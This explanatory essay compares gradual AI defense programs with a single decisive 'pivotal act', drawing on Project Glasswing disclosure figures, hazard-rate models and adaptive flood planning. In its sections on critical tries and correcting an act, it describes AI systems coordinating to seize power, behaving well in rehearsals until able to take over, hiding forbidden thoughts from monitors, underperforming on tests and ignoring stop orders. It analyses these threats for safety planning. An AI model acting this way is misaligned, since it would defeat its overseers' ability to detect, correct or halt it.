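Fixing the flaws has been much slower, particularly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by May 22 had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

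Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for flaws of every severity in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones in November:

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

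Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from 6 percent, but the number still unfixed had tripled. They fixed about 100 a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, so some of those may be false alarms that need no fix. On the other hand, a flaw counts as fixed in these figures once the maintainers release a patch, whether or not users install it.

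In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May results, complaining that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had said it was withholding details until users were protected, which is a good reason but makes its claims hard to check.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes what happened to 34 of Anthropic's reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers decided that 19 weren't security flaws and that six were minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure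 doesn't cover reports it sent without a review. Skipping the review gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Anthropic reports 629 fixes in total, but VulnCheck counts only the 217 marked in Anthropic's public ledger and calls the project a staggering failure on that basis. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the lower figure. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice, yet VulnCheck takes a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people, some of whom might be attackers, are finding the flaws first.

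So far, little evidence suggests that the project has helped attackers. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used only two, though it can count only attacks that somebody noticed. A flaw that Anthropic finds and keeps secret is no more dangerous than before, unless somebody steals the list. The danger grows when a flaw becomes public before it is fixed. By convention, researchers publish a flaw about 90 days after discovering it, and an overloaded maintainer may not have fixed it by then. Anthropic acknowledges that a period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks."

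Companies that can change their own code have done better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests the delay comes mostly from having too few people with the time and authority to make repairs. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). For a stabilization program, Glasswing is a warning that AI can greatly speed up finding mistakes without doing much to speed up repairing them.

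### Protected people take more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, so they were less likely to die in a crash but killed more pedestrians. Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect than he did, and seat belts clearly save lives.

AI companies might react more strongly than drivers, because they compete with one another and testing is expensive. A company that expects a worldwide defense to stop any rogue AI may spend less on making sure its own AI doesn't go rogue.

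Suppose companies think a defense stops 90 percent of rogue AI systems, and they take ten times as much risk as before. If they are right, the danger stays the same. If the defense stops only half, the danger is five times what it was without one. People who overestimate a defense can therefore end up much worse off than people who have none. A new defense is especially easy to overestimate, because repelling a handful of attacks is little evidence of how often it will fail.

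### Would anyone oppose the preparations?

Most of these problems arise only when there is an attacker who can move to unprotected targets, study the patches or strike before the defense is ready. If nobody is attacking yet, builders could leave a defense half-finished for years without much danger, apart from the risk that companies become careless and create the first rogue AI themselves.

Drexler's plan assumes a situation like this. In Section 32.4 of his 2019 report, titled "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", he argues that a civilization with superhuman AI services could devote enormous resources to a goal as important as its own security. He doesn't argue there that the preparation would be unopposed.

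His claim that AI services can reach a superhuman level before dangerous agents exist supports part of the assumption. If it is right, no rogue AI will exist to interfere at the start. But criminals and hostile governments already exist, and they could use AI services too. Software defenders already have to prepare while under attack. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview.

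The assumption would also fail if a government believed that the finished defense would leave it at someone else's mercy. Drexler expects powerful actors to strike first against an AGI that tries to take over the world, and they might do the same to a defensive program if they couldn't tell the two apart. An AI that can design a global defense can presumably design weapons too.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any country that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They reason that if the leading country lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. A rival could secretly launch cyberattacks on the project or, in the extreme case, bomb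 its data centers.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear policy of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They hope the threat of sabotage will discourage any country from trying to dominate the others. But their list of weapons that could upset the nuclear balance includes a missile defense that could prevent retaliation. A country could therefore provoke sabotage by building a system it sincerely considered defensive.

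Governments have attacked unfinished projects before. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor shortly before it was due to start operating, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq then expanded its nuclear weapons program in secret, so the attack didn't end the danger that had prompted it.

Rivals would not necessarily sabotage a defensive AI program. They might not find out about it in time, might fear retaliation or might want the protection for themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making data centers more open to inspection. Inspections could reassure a rival that a program was defensive, but they could also show the rival how little time it had left to stop it.

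### The danger over a five-year program

The hazard rate is the chance per year of the catastrophe that a program is meant to prevent. Multiply the average hazard rate by the number of years to get the total hazard, H. The chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe is then

e^(−H)

Suppose the hazard rate is 4 percent a year when a five-year program begins. In the simplest case, every step helps and the rate falls steadily to zero. The average rate is then 2 percent a year, so H is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90 percent.

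Suppose the half-built defense raises the danger for any of the reasons above, so that the rate climbs to 8 percent at the midpoint and then falls to zero. H is 0.06 × 2.5 for the first half plus 0.04 × 2.5 for the second, or 0.25, and the chance of survival drops to about 78 percent.

With no program, the chance of surviving those five years would be 82 percent. The program is therefore slightly more dangerous than doing nothing while it lasts. But a finished defense ends the danger, while a world without one still faces a risk of 4 percent a year. After six years and three months, the overall chance of survival is higher with the program than without it.

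All of this assumes that people finish. At the midpoint, they have three options:

| Choice at the midpoint | Chance of surviving the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Finish the program as planned | 90% |
| Withdraw the defense and return to 4% a year | 67% |
| Stop for good and stay at 8% a year | 45% |

Stopping for good is by far the worst option, but people could easily end up there without choosing it. A parliament might cut funding for new construction while voters refused to give up the protection they had, or a rival might sabotage the second half of the program. People may also be unable to go back to 4 percent if they have lost old skills or attackers have grown stronger.

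The people deciding whether to start should therefore ask how likely the program is to stall. Over twelve and a half years from the start, the chance of survival is 78 percent if they finish, 39 percent if they stop for good at the midpoint and 61 percent if they never begin. On these figures, starting is better only if the chance of stalling is below about 44 percent.

Speed also affects the chance of survival. If the program went through the same rise and fall in two and a half years instead of five, the chance would be 88 percent, and if it took ten years, 61 percent. This is a problem for the gradual route, because taking more time over each step also helps people find their mistakes.

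The numbers are invented, and the hazard rate in a real program would be very hard to measure. The example keeps the danger at 4 percent if people do nothing. If better AI would raise the danger anyway, starting a program becomes more attractive. But if the finished defense didn't bring the hazard rate below about 3.4 percent, people at the midpoint would do better over the next ten years by withdrawing the defense than by finishing it.

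### Defenses that help at every stage

Some defenses start lowering the danger with the first step. One example is formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof. Drexler cites seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers in Australia verified in 2009. In a later American military project, engineers installed it on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of hackers control of one part of the onboard computer, but the hackers couldn't break into the rest.

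A hospital that installs verified software is safer even if no other hospital does. The proof doesn't show attackers flaws in anyone else's computers, and the software doesn't threaten another country's weapons. Spies who rely on breaking into computers might dislike it, but they would have much less reason to start a war over it than a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a less demanding change, which is to rewrite important programs in languages such as Rust. Such languages prevent many errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Programmers can replace one component at a time, and each replacement leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find.

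A program made of steps like these would follow the first path in the example, where the hazard rate falls steadily. If the program ran out of money at the midpoint, the rate would be 2 percent, and the chance of surviving the next ten years would be 82 percent. Stopping there would be disappointing, but people would still be safer than at the start, when the chance was 67 percent.

Verified software has taken a lot of work to produce, however. The seL4 kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 20 person-years. Large operating systems have tens of millions of lines. AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but attackers can still go around the verified part. Verified software also does nothing to stop a rogue AI that already has its own computers and is using them to design a biological weapon.

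## The case for a single decisive act

A decisive act that works quickly avoids years of relying on a half-built defense. Rivals and rogue AI systems have little time to study the defense, get around it or attack before it is ready. The drawback is that success depends on a single attempt. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks nothing weaker could protect the world in time.

### Why weak AI would not be enough

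Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* begins with a deadline, since other developers soon catch up with the first one to build AGI. In a written conversation in September 2021, he told Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, that in the best case only a few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years. They could choose not to make it dangerously powerful during that time, but one of them would also have to use it to stop everybody else.

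Yudkowsky argues that building only AI that is too weak to hurt anyone doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An AI that is harmless merely because it is weak, he says, probably can't do much that people couldn't already do, and people can't stop every dangerous AI project now. He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop those projects.

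An AI strong enough to carry out the decisive act could also do terrible harm. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which is impossible because both tasks need the same skills. Similarly, an AI that can design machines to destroy every advanced chip can probably design machines to attack people, so its developers would have to rely on it choosing not to.

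He doesn't think people could protect themselves by checking the AI's plan either. If they could work out all its consequences, they would hardly have needed the AI to find it. Someone from the thirteenth century, he says, could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is correspondingly low. He would accept an AI that carried out the act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Few people would accept that risk unless they thought, as he does, that the alternative was almost certain extinction.

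The claim that no weak act exists is hard to test. People have looked for one and failed, which is some evidence, but Yudkowsky doesn't prove that the search was thorough. His argument is also about what one weak system could do, whereas Drexler's plan uses many bounded services, which could build strong physical defenses together even if none could alone. The deadline is therefore a stronger objection to Drexler's plan than the weakness of each system.

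### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if it were badly aligned. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He says either a deadline or a single try would be a huge challenge by itself, and he expects people to face both.

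The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since it could contain poison that kills them. They don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practicing in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Having only one try is therefore most worrying if practice with weaker AI doesn't prepare people for stronger AI, for instance because the AI is hiding its motives.

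Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe from a takeover even if it wants one. After that, their safety depends on its motives. People may not notice when an AI gains the advantage. Getting through the first critical try is also not enough, because a more powerful AI could be dangerous in new ways.

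A group of AI systems could have this advantage even if no single system did. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people could prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | It tries to take over by itself | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AI systems working together | They all agree to try | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating |
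| Several AI systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at nearly the same time | Very difficult, since cutting off their communication isn't enough |
| Several AI systems acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another | Stop each one and recover before the next one tries |

### A critical try inside a gradual program

A gradual program has a serious problem. People may need an AI defender to stop a superhuman AI hacker, and other AI systems to supervise that defender. Each added system makes it harder for any one system to take over, but gives more power to the AI systems as a group.

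Suppose a program adds twenty defensive services. After the fourteenth, the services control so many networks, power stations and data centers that people couldn't stop them if they all turned hostile. The officials who approved the fourteenth may have seen nothing unusual about it, but if the services are hostile and able to coordinate, the officials will have no chance to learn from their mistake. The fourteenth step and the six after it are therefore all critical tries, and people may not know when the first of these seven came.

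Carlsmith thinks people might be able to prevent such a situation, or at least delay it. They could use AI systems that aren't agents, tools whose behavior humans can verify, and defenses much stronger than the attacks against them, and they could do some of the work themselves. Monitoring how AI systems communicate may also prevent those that restrain one another from coordinating. This is fairly close to Drexler's approach, which uses bounded tasks and few channels of communication. But Carlsmith expects that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AI agents will probably gain a decisive advantage eventually.

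A critical try can still be much safer when disaster requires several systems to fail together than when it depends on a single system. Suppose a takeover requires five services to be hostile, and each has a 10 percent chance of being hostile. If those chances are independent, all five will be hostile in one case in 100,000. The chance could be as high as one in ten if developers built them all from the same flawed model.

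If one AI starts to seize power six months before the next, people may be able to stop it and recover. But a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once, and systems that saw one rebellion begin might join in because they expected to share the gains.

### Reducing the danger without one act

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that AI systems could take over abruptly with little chance of resistance. He also expects that companies can build profitable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary product failures may not force them to solve it in time.

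But he accuses Yudkowsky of moving between the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try and the claim, which he rejects, that they can't learn anything useful from failures before it. For example, researchers can study whether weaker AI systems change their behavior to look better aligned than they are. He also expects developers to see AIs with slightly less impressive abilities before they see one that can build advanced nanotechnology, because training strongly favors systems that show what they can do.

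Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He lists three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger without one, none of which has to be decisive by itself. It could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy presumably means easy opportunities, such as unsecured computers.

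Events in 2026 give this some support. Project Glasswing used up some free energy by helping people fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them, although repairs lagged far behind. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that visible failures can change a company's behavior, at least briefly.

Christiano also worries about the politics of a decisive act. A laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual political success, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

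Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements with Yudkowsky without arguing for them, so his list is more useful for seeing where they differ than for deciding who is right. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests talking about an "AI defense system" instead of a pivotal act, because nobody knows what form the protection should take. It adds that the aligned AI must still be capable enough to be part of that system. Yudkowsky's objection to weak AI therefore applies to Christiano's proposals too. Better research and convincing demonstrations won't protect anyone unless they lead to something that stops a dangerous AI.

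Andrew Critch accepts that an AI weak enough to be harmless couldn't prevent every other AGI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he takes this as a reason why no single group should try. He had already warned in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that an AGI asked to carry out or even recommend such an act might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its developers didn't understand.

This is a strong objection, because a hostile AI could have its own reasons to recommend the act. Destroying every other laboratory's chips would protect people from rival AI systems, but it would also protect the hostile AI from those rivals. The AI's developers would then have fewer independent systems to check its work or stop it. Yudkowsky agrees that running such an AI is extremely dangerous, but he answers that somebody will soon run one anyway, probably with less care.

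### An act that buys little time

Many versions of the act are meant to give people time to design a better AI. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* argues that stopping every rival might not gain them much time. Even if a limited AI removed all time pressure from outside, the designers could still face "internal time pressure", which comes from their own situation.

For example, millions of people might be dying of diseases that a more powerful AI could cure, or members of the group might fear that their colleagues were about to seize control. The group might then rush to decide what goals the next AI should have, and miss a serious flaw in one of the proposed goals that they would have found with another year of work. The act would have saved the group from its rivals, but the group would still have to make another irreversible decision in a hurry.

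The post assumes this pressure in order to show what could follow, so it is not evidence that the pressure is likely. But it weakens the idea that a decisive act automatically gives people plenty of time to correct their mistakes. How much time they get depends partly on who controls the AI and how patient everyone else is.

### How long a lead might last

The best current evidence about how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months.

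The gap seems larger for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch also found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

These estimates depend heavily on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may overstate the gap if testers run open models through outside companies that reduce the models' quality. The AI newsletter Interconnects questions whether another leading index represents the frontier well. It predicts that open models will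 stay close in coding while closed models move on to new and more valuable tasks.

Even with an exact figure, a defender wouldn't know how much time it had. The nearest rival might be another company with a closed model, perhaps only weeks behind. A thief who copied the leader's model wouldn't be behind at all, and neither would the leader's own AI if it went rogue. On the other hand, a developer may have a much stronger unreleased model, and a rival with an equally good model may lack the computers or the desire to cause a catastrophe.

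Developers can also use up a lead by being careful. A delay like the one Anthropic announced, from November to January, would erase about half of a four-month lead if everyone else kept working. All these figures describe present models, none of which is known to be capable of a decisive act. The gap could widen or close before such an AI exists.

A lead of four to seven months is within the range Yudkowsky gave Ngo. That is far too short to finish a five-year program before others catch up, although strong AI might do a lot of design work in that time. A decisive act might not be ready in time either.

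### Could people correct a decisive act?

Developers could make the act as narrow as possible, so there would be fewer effects to check and repair. Yudkowsky wants the least dangerous and most easily aligned act that is still strong enough. When Ngo suggested having AI solve the alignment problem, Yudkowsky replied that engineering nanomachines would be less dangerous, because alignment research would require the AI to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He expects that any solution people could deploy would mostly consist of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need.

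A narrow task doesn't make the AI's abilities equally narrow, as the example of the red and blue cars shows. Yudkowsky's plan also relies on "corrigibility", the willingness to accept correction. He reports that his institute tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would accept a shutdown but not try to cause one. Christiano considers this only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because a small institute would probably fail at most problems that whole research fields solve routinely.

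Developers could find some mistakes by rehearsing on their own data centers or in simulation. *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at actually burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. Christiano expects early powerful AI to learn from small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects. If so, developers could watch many parts of the work before attempting the whole.

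Rehearsals test the machines better than they test the AI's motives, because a hostile AI could behave well until it was able to take over. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only then, and others to come back after developers thought they had fixed them.

The developers could also decide in advance when to stop. Yudkowsky's alarm would go off if the AI began thinking about forbidden subjects. If they responded by training the AI until the alarm stopped, they might only teach it to hide those thoughts. The alarm protects them only if they are prepared to abandon the project, perhaps while competitors are catching up.

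Stopping is harder once the act has begun, because a half-finished act may leave the world in more danger than one never started. Designers could make the machines shut down unless a human renewed their permission every hour. But if someone halted them after they had destroyed 90 percent of the world's AI chips, the owners of the remaining 10 percent would control all the computing power left, and every government would know about the attack.

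Temporary effects would be easier to correct than permanent ones. An AI might disable chips for a year instead of destroying them, and people could let the shutdown lapse if it turned out to be a mistake. Rob Bensinger has suggested running thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Critch lists threats among the ways a laboratory might shut down its competitors. A successful threat leaves the competitors' hardware intact, so it is easier to reverse than a physical attack, though it might still start a war.

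If people have to renew a temporary act every year, it becomes a series of steps. They get regular chances to reconsider, but somebody has to keep the power to intervene for as long as the danger lasts.

These precautions would help most if the plan contained an honest mistake. They would help less against a hostile AI, which could exceed its task, behave well in every rehearsal and ignore an order to stop. So even if designers could correct an act after misjudging its effects, they might be unable to correct it if they had misjudged the AI.

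### Comparing the plans with numbers

The earlier models make it possible to compare the two plans directly. The earlier program of twenty steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious error, avoids a fatal mistake about 90.5 percent of the time if people catch 90 percent of the errors. Suppose it takes five years, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe from rogue AI falls steadily from h to zero. The overall chance of success is then

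0.905 × e^(−2.5h)

The decisive act takes six months to prepare and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The danger stays at h while people wait, and a successful act removes it completely. The chance that the act saves the world is

0.8 × e^(−0.5h)

The steps do better than the act only if h is below about 6 percent a year. At 4 percent, the steps succeed 82 percent of the time and the act 78 percent. At 10 percent, the steps succeed 70 percent of the time and the act 76 percent.

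All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and fairly small changes move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | The steps do better if the starting rate is below |
|---|---|
| None | 6% a year |
| People catch 95% of errors | 9% |
| People catch 80% of errors | 1% |
| The act succeeds 50% of the time | 30% |
| The act succeeds 90% of the time | 0.3% |
| The act takes two years to prepare | 25% |
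| The steps take ten years | 3% |
| The half-built defense doubles the danger by the midpoint | 2% |
| The last seven steps are critical tries, and people catch only half of the errors in them | Never |

In the last row, the program avoids a fatal mistake only 78 percent of the time, so the act is better even if rogue AI poses no danger during the program. A gradual program can therefore lose most of its advantage if, partway through, its services become able to take over.

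The model also shows how someone can favor a decisive act while expecting it to fail. If the starting rate were 50 percent a year, the steps would succeed only 26 percent of the time, and the act would be the better choice if its chance of working were above about 33 percent. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about how dangerous waiting would be.

A short lead hardly affects the comparison. If nobody else has dangerous AI for the first four months, the break-even rate stays at about 6 percent, because both plans benefit almost equally from those safe months. With a two-year lead, the longest in Yudkowsky's range, the rate rises to about 14 percent.

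Being able to abort the act matters much more. The comparison so far treats every failed act as fatal. Suppose instead that half of the failures end in a harmless abort, after which people begin the twenty steps. At a starting rate of 4 percent, trying the act first succeeds 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the steps alone. The steps alone do better only if the starting rate is below about 1 percent.

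An abort would probably do some harm, because rivals might find out what the developers had planned. But even if their discovery doubled the danger during the twenty steps, the plan would still succeed about 86 percent of the time, since only one attempt in ten ends in an abort. The assumption that developers would catch half of the failures is harder to defend, because the failure Yudkowsky fears most is an AI that gives them no reason to abort until it is too late.

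## Planning steps so that they stay correctable

Anyone who takes the gradual route, whether from the start or after aborting a decisive act, has to decide the order of the steps and when to pause and check them. Planners in other fields, especially water management, have developed methods for doing this under "deep uncertainty", when experts don't know or can't agree on how likely the possible futures are.

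### Policies as experiments

In 1978 the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described adaptive management, mainly for forests, fisheries and other natural resources. Managers using this approach predict what a policy will do, measure its effects, and change the policy when the effects differ from the prediction.

Holling thought trial and error had served people well for most of history, but that it works only if someone survives the trial to learn from it, the trial doesn't change the environment irreversibly, and people are willing to start again after a failure. He thought these conditions were becoming harder to meet in modern projects. For example, engineers can test each part of a nuclear plant until it breaks, but they can't do that to the whole plant. Even when a mistake is reversible, people who have staked money and prestige on it often prefer to spend more on fixing it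 than to start again.

He also warned that a natural system may absorb one small disturbance after another, with no sign of trouble to alert its managers, until one more flips it into a different state.

Adaptive management is much easier to recommend than to do. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013) reviewed its use in conservation and ecosystem management. Of the 1,336 articles it found, only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Officials in charge of AI defenses could also call their program adaptive and measure very little.

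### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) gives a more detailed method. Planners choose signposts, measurements that show whether the plan is still working. For each signpost they set a trigger, a value at which they will take a prepared action. Every action also has a "sell-by date", when it will stop meeting the plan's goals. This date depends on how the future turns out, so planners estimate a range. They then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with stations where they can switch actions.

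The map also shows when one choice rules out another. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water and drains into the sea. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise too, so that it still drains by gravity, or keep it at its present level and pump the water out. If they keep it low, they can't raise it to store extra water for droughts. In a simplified analysis, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing policy would work for about 30 more years, which leaves time to learn more before choosing.

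They concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Even following one plan for decades isn't enough unless there is a rival plan to compare it with.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Thames Estuary 2100 is a plan to protect London and the rest of the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The plan covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The agency checks for changes every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

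The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood defenses and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier is a row of movable gates that protects central London. The agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average, because it can't maintain the gates properly if it closes them too often. Higher walls upstream would let it leave the gates open for more tides.

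The first full review found that the sea was rising faster. It had risen by an average of 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990 onward. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what the agency changed:

- The upstream defenses now have to be ready by 2050 instead of 2065.
- The agency will choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, to allow enough time for planning before the new defenses are due in 2070.
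- It had favored two options for the barrier, but the costs and benefits of all the options now look closer, so it has kept all of them open.

The agency also corrected its forecast of how much tidal habitat the estuary would lose, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

This is a success, since the planners noticed a change and moved a deadline while they still had 27 years to meet the new one. But so far they have mostly corrected dates and forecasts, and haven't had to remove a barrier that turned out to be a mistake. Some signposts were also hard to interpret. River flows seemed to be increasing, for example, but they vary so much naturally that the agency couldn't tell whether the increase would last.

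The plan also has the advantage that the sea rises slowly. At 3.6 millimeters a year, it would rise only about 11 centimeters in the 30 years between the decision about the barrier and the deadline for finishing it. The danger from AI might grow much faster. Suppose it doubles every T years, and people need L years to notice that it has reached the trigger and build a defense. To finish before the danger reaches the most they can tolerate, they have to set the trigger at

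(highest tolerable danger) × 2^(−L/T)

Suppose the danger doubles every six months, building the defense takes two years, and officials check once a year. L can then be as long as three years, enough time for the danger to double six times, so officials would have to start building when it was only 1/64 of what they could tolerate. If they checked every month, they could wait until it was about 1/18. If they checked every five years, as on the Thames, the danger could grow a thousandfold between checks.

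A trigger set that low will probably cause some false alarms, and voters may not want to pay for protection against a danger that still looks tiny. Unlike sea level, the signposts for AI can also be manipulated, since a company can hide how capable its AI is and an AI might deliberately do badly on tests.

### A program of five steps

A stabilization program could combine measures that people already use or discuss. It could verify the most critical software with mathematical proofs and patch the rest. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders so that nobody can buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Inspectors could monitor the large computing clusters where developers train and run AI. Governments could deploy physical security systems, such as sensors and drones that can stop an attack.

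| Step | What could be wrong? | When would it show? | Can people undo it? | Is the world safer if the program stops there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify critical software | The proof leaves out something important | Perhaps years later, when an attacker exploits it | Yes, if they keep the old version | Yes |
| 2. Patch other software | A patch crashes computers or shows attackers the flaw | Crashes at once, attacks within hours or days | They can withdraw a patch, but publishing a flaw is irreversible | Usually, once most users have installed the published patches |
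| 3. Screen DNA orders | Screening misses dangerous DNA or blocks useful research | Blocked researchers soon complain, but a miss may show only in an outbreak | Yes, companies can change the rules quickly | Yes, although some buyers may go to companies that don't screen |
| 4. Monitor large clusters | Inspectors miss hidden clusters, or one government uses the system against others | False alarms quickly, abuse perhaps after years, misses perhaps never | Yes at first, but it gets harder as institutions grow around it | Probably, if rival countries share control |
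| 5. Deploy physical security systems | Machines kill people by mistake, or rivals see them as weapons | Accidents at once, rivals' reactions over years, other flaws perhaps only in an attack | In effect, no. People can switch the machines off, but can't reverse deaths or make rivals forget the technology | Not necessarily, since a half-built system may provoke an attack |

The first three steps can start together because none of them needs the others to be finished. People shouldn't leave known flaws unpatched during the years it may take to verify a large program. These steps come first because people can usually stop after any of them and still be safer than before. The later steps also rely on the first two, since an attacker who broke into the software controlling a fleet of security drones could use the drones as weapons.

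Monitoring comes before physical security so that inspectors can learn how often their detectors are wrong before anyone connects those detectors to machines that can use force. At first, the monitoring system should only report what it finds. Letting it cut off a data center's power is much more dangerous and should require separate approval.

DNA screening provides an example of a mistake that people caught in time because they looked for it. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They worked only on computers and never made the toxins. Before publishing, they told the software's suppliers in confidence, and most of them improved their programs. The improved software still missed about 3 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

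This order's main drawback is leaving some of the worst dangers until late. The first three steps would do little to stop a rogue AI that already had its own computers and factories. If people expected one within two years, they might have to start monitoring immediately, with software that nobody had verified. Before step 5, they could also apply Nitze's conditions for missile shields, which require that an enemy be unable to destroy the system easily or overwhelm it cheaply.

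### How much time the precautions take

Several rules could help keep such a program correctable, but most of them take time. Suppose the first three steps take a year together, and steps 4 and 5 take a year each. Without any of these rules, the program would take three years.

The simplest rule is to wait after each stage for errors to show. If error latency averages d, and a hidden error is equally likely to come to light in any month, the share that people discover after waiting for time w is

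1 − e^(−w/d)

Waiting as long as the average latency reveals only 63 percent of errors. Finding 90 percent takes 2.3 times as long, or about seven months if the average is three months. The program would need two such waits, one before step 4 and one before step 5, adding 14 months. If the average were two years, each wait would last more than four and a half years. Waiting won't reveal errors that only an attack would expose, so people should use the time to stage attacks.

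Approvals could also expire unless somebody renews them. Laws that work this way have "sunset clauses", and their record is mixed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. But the sunset clause gave critics some leverage. When the two provisions came up for renewal in 2015, Congress restored them only after ending the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

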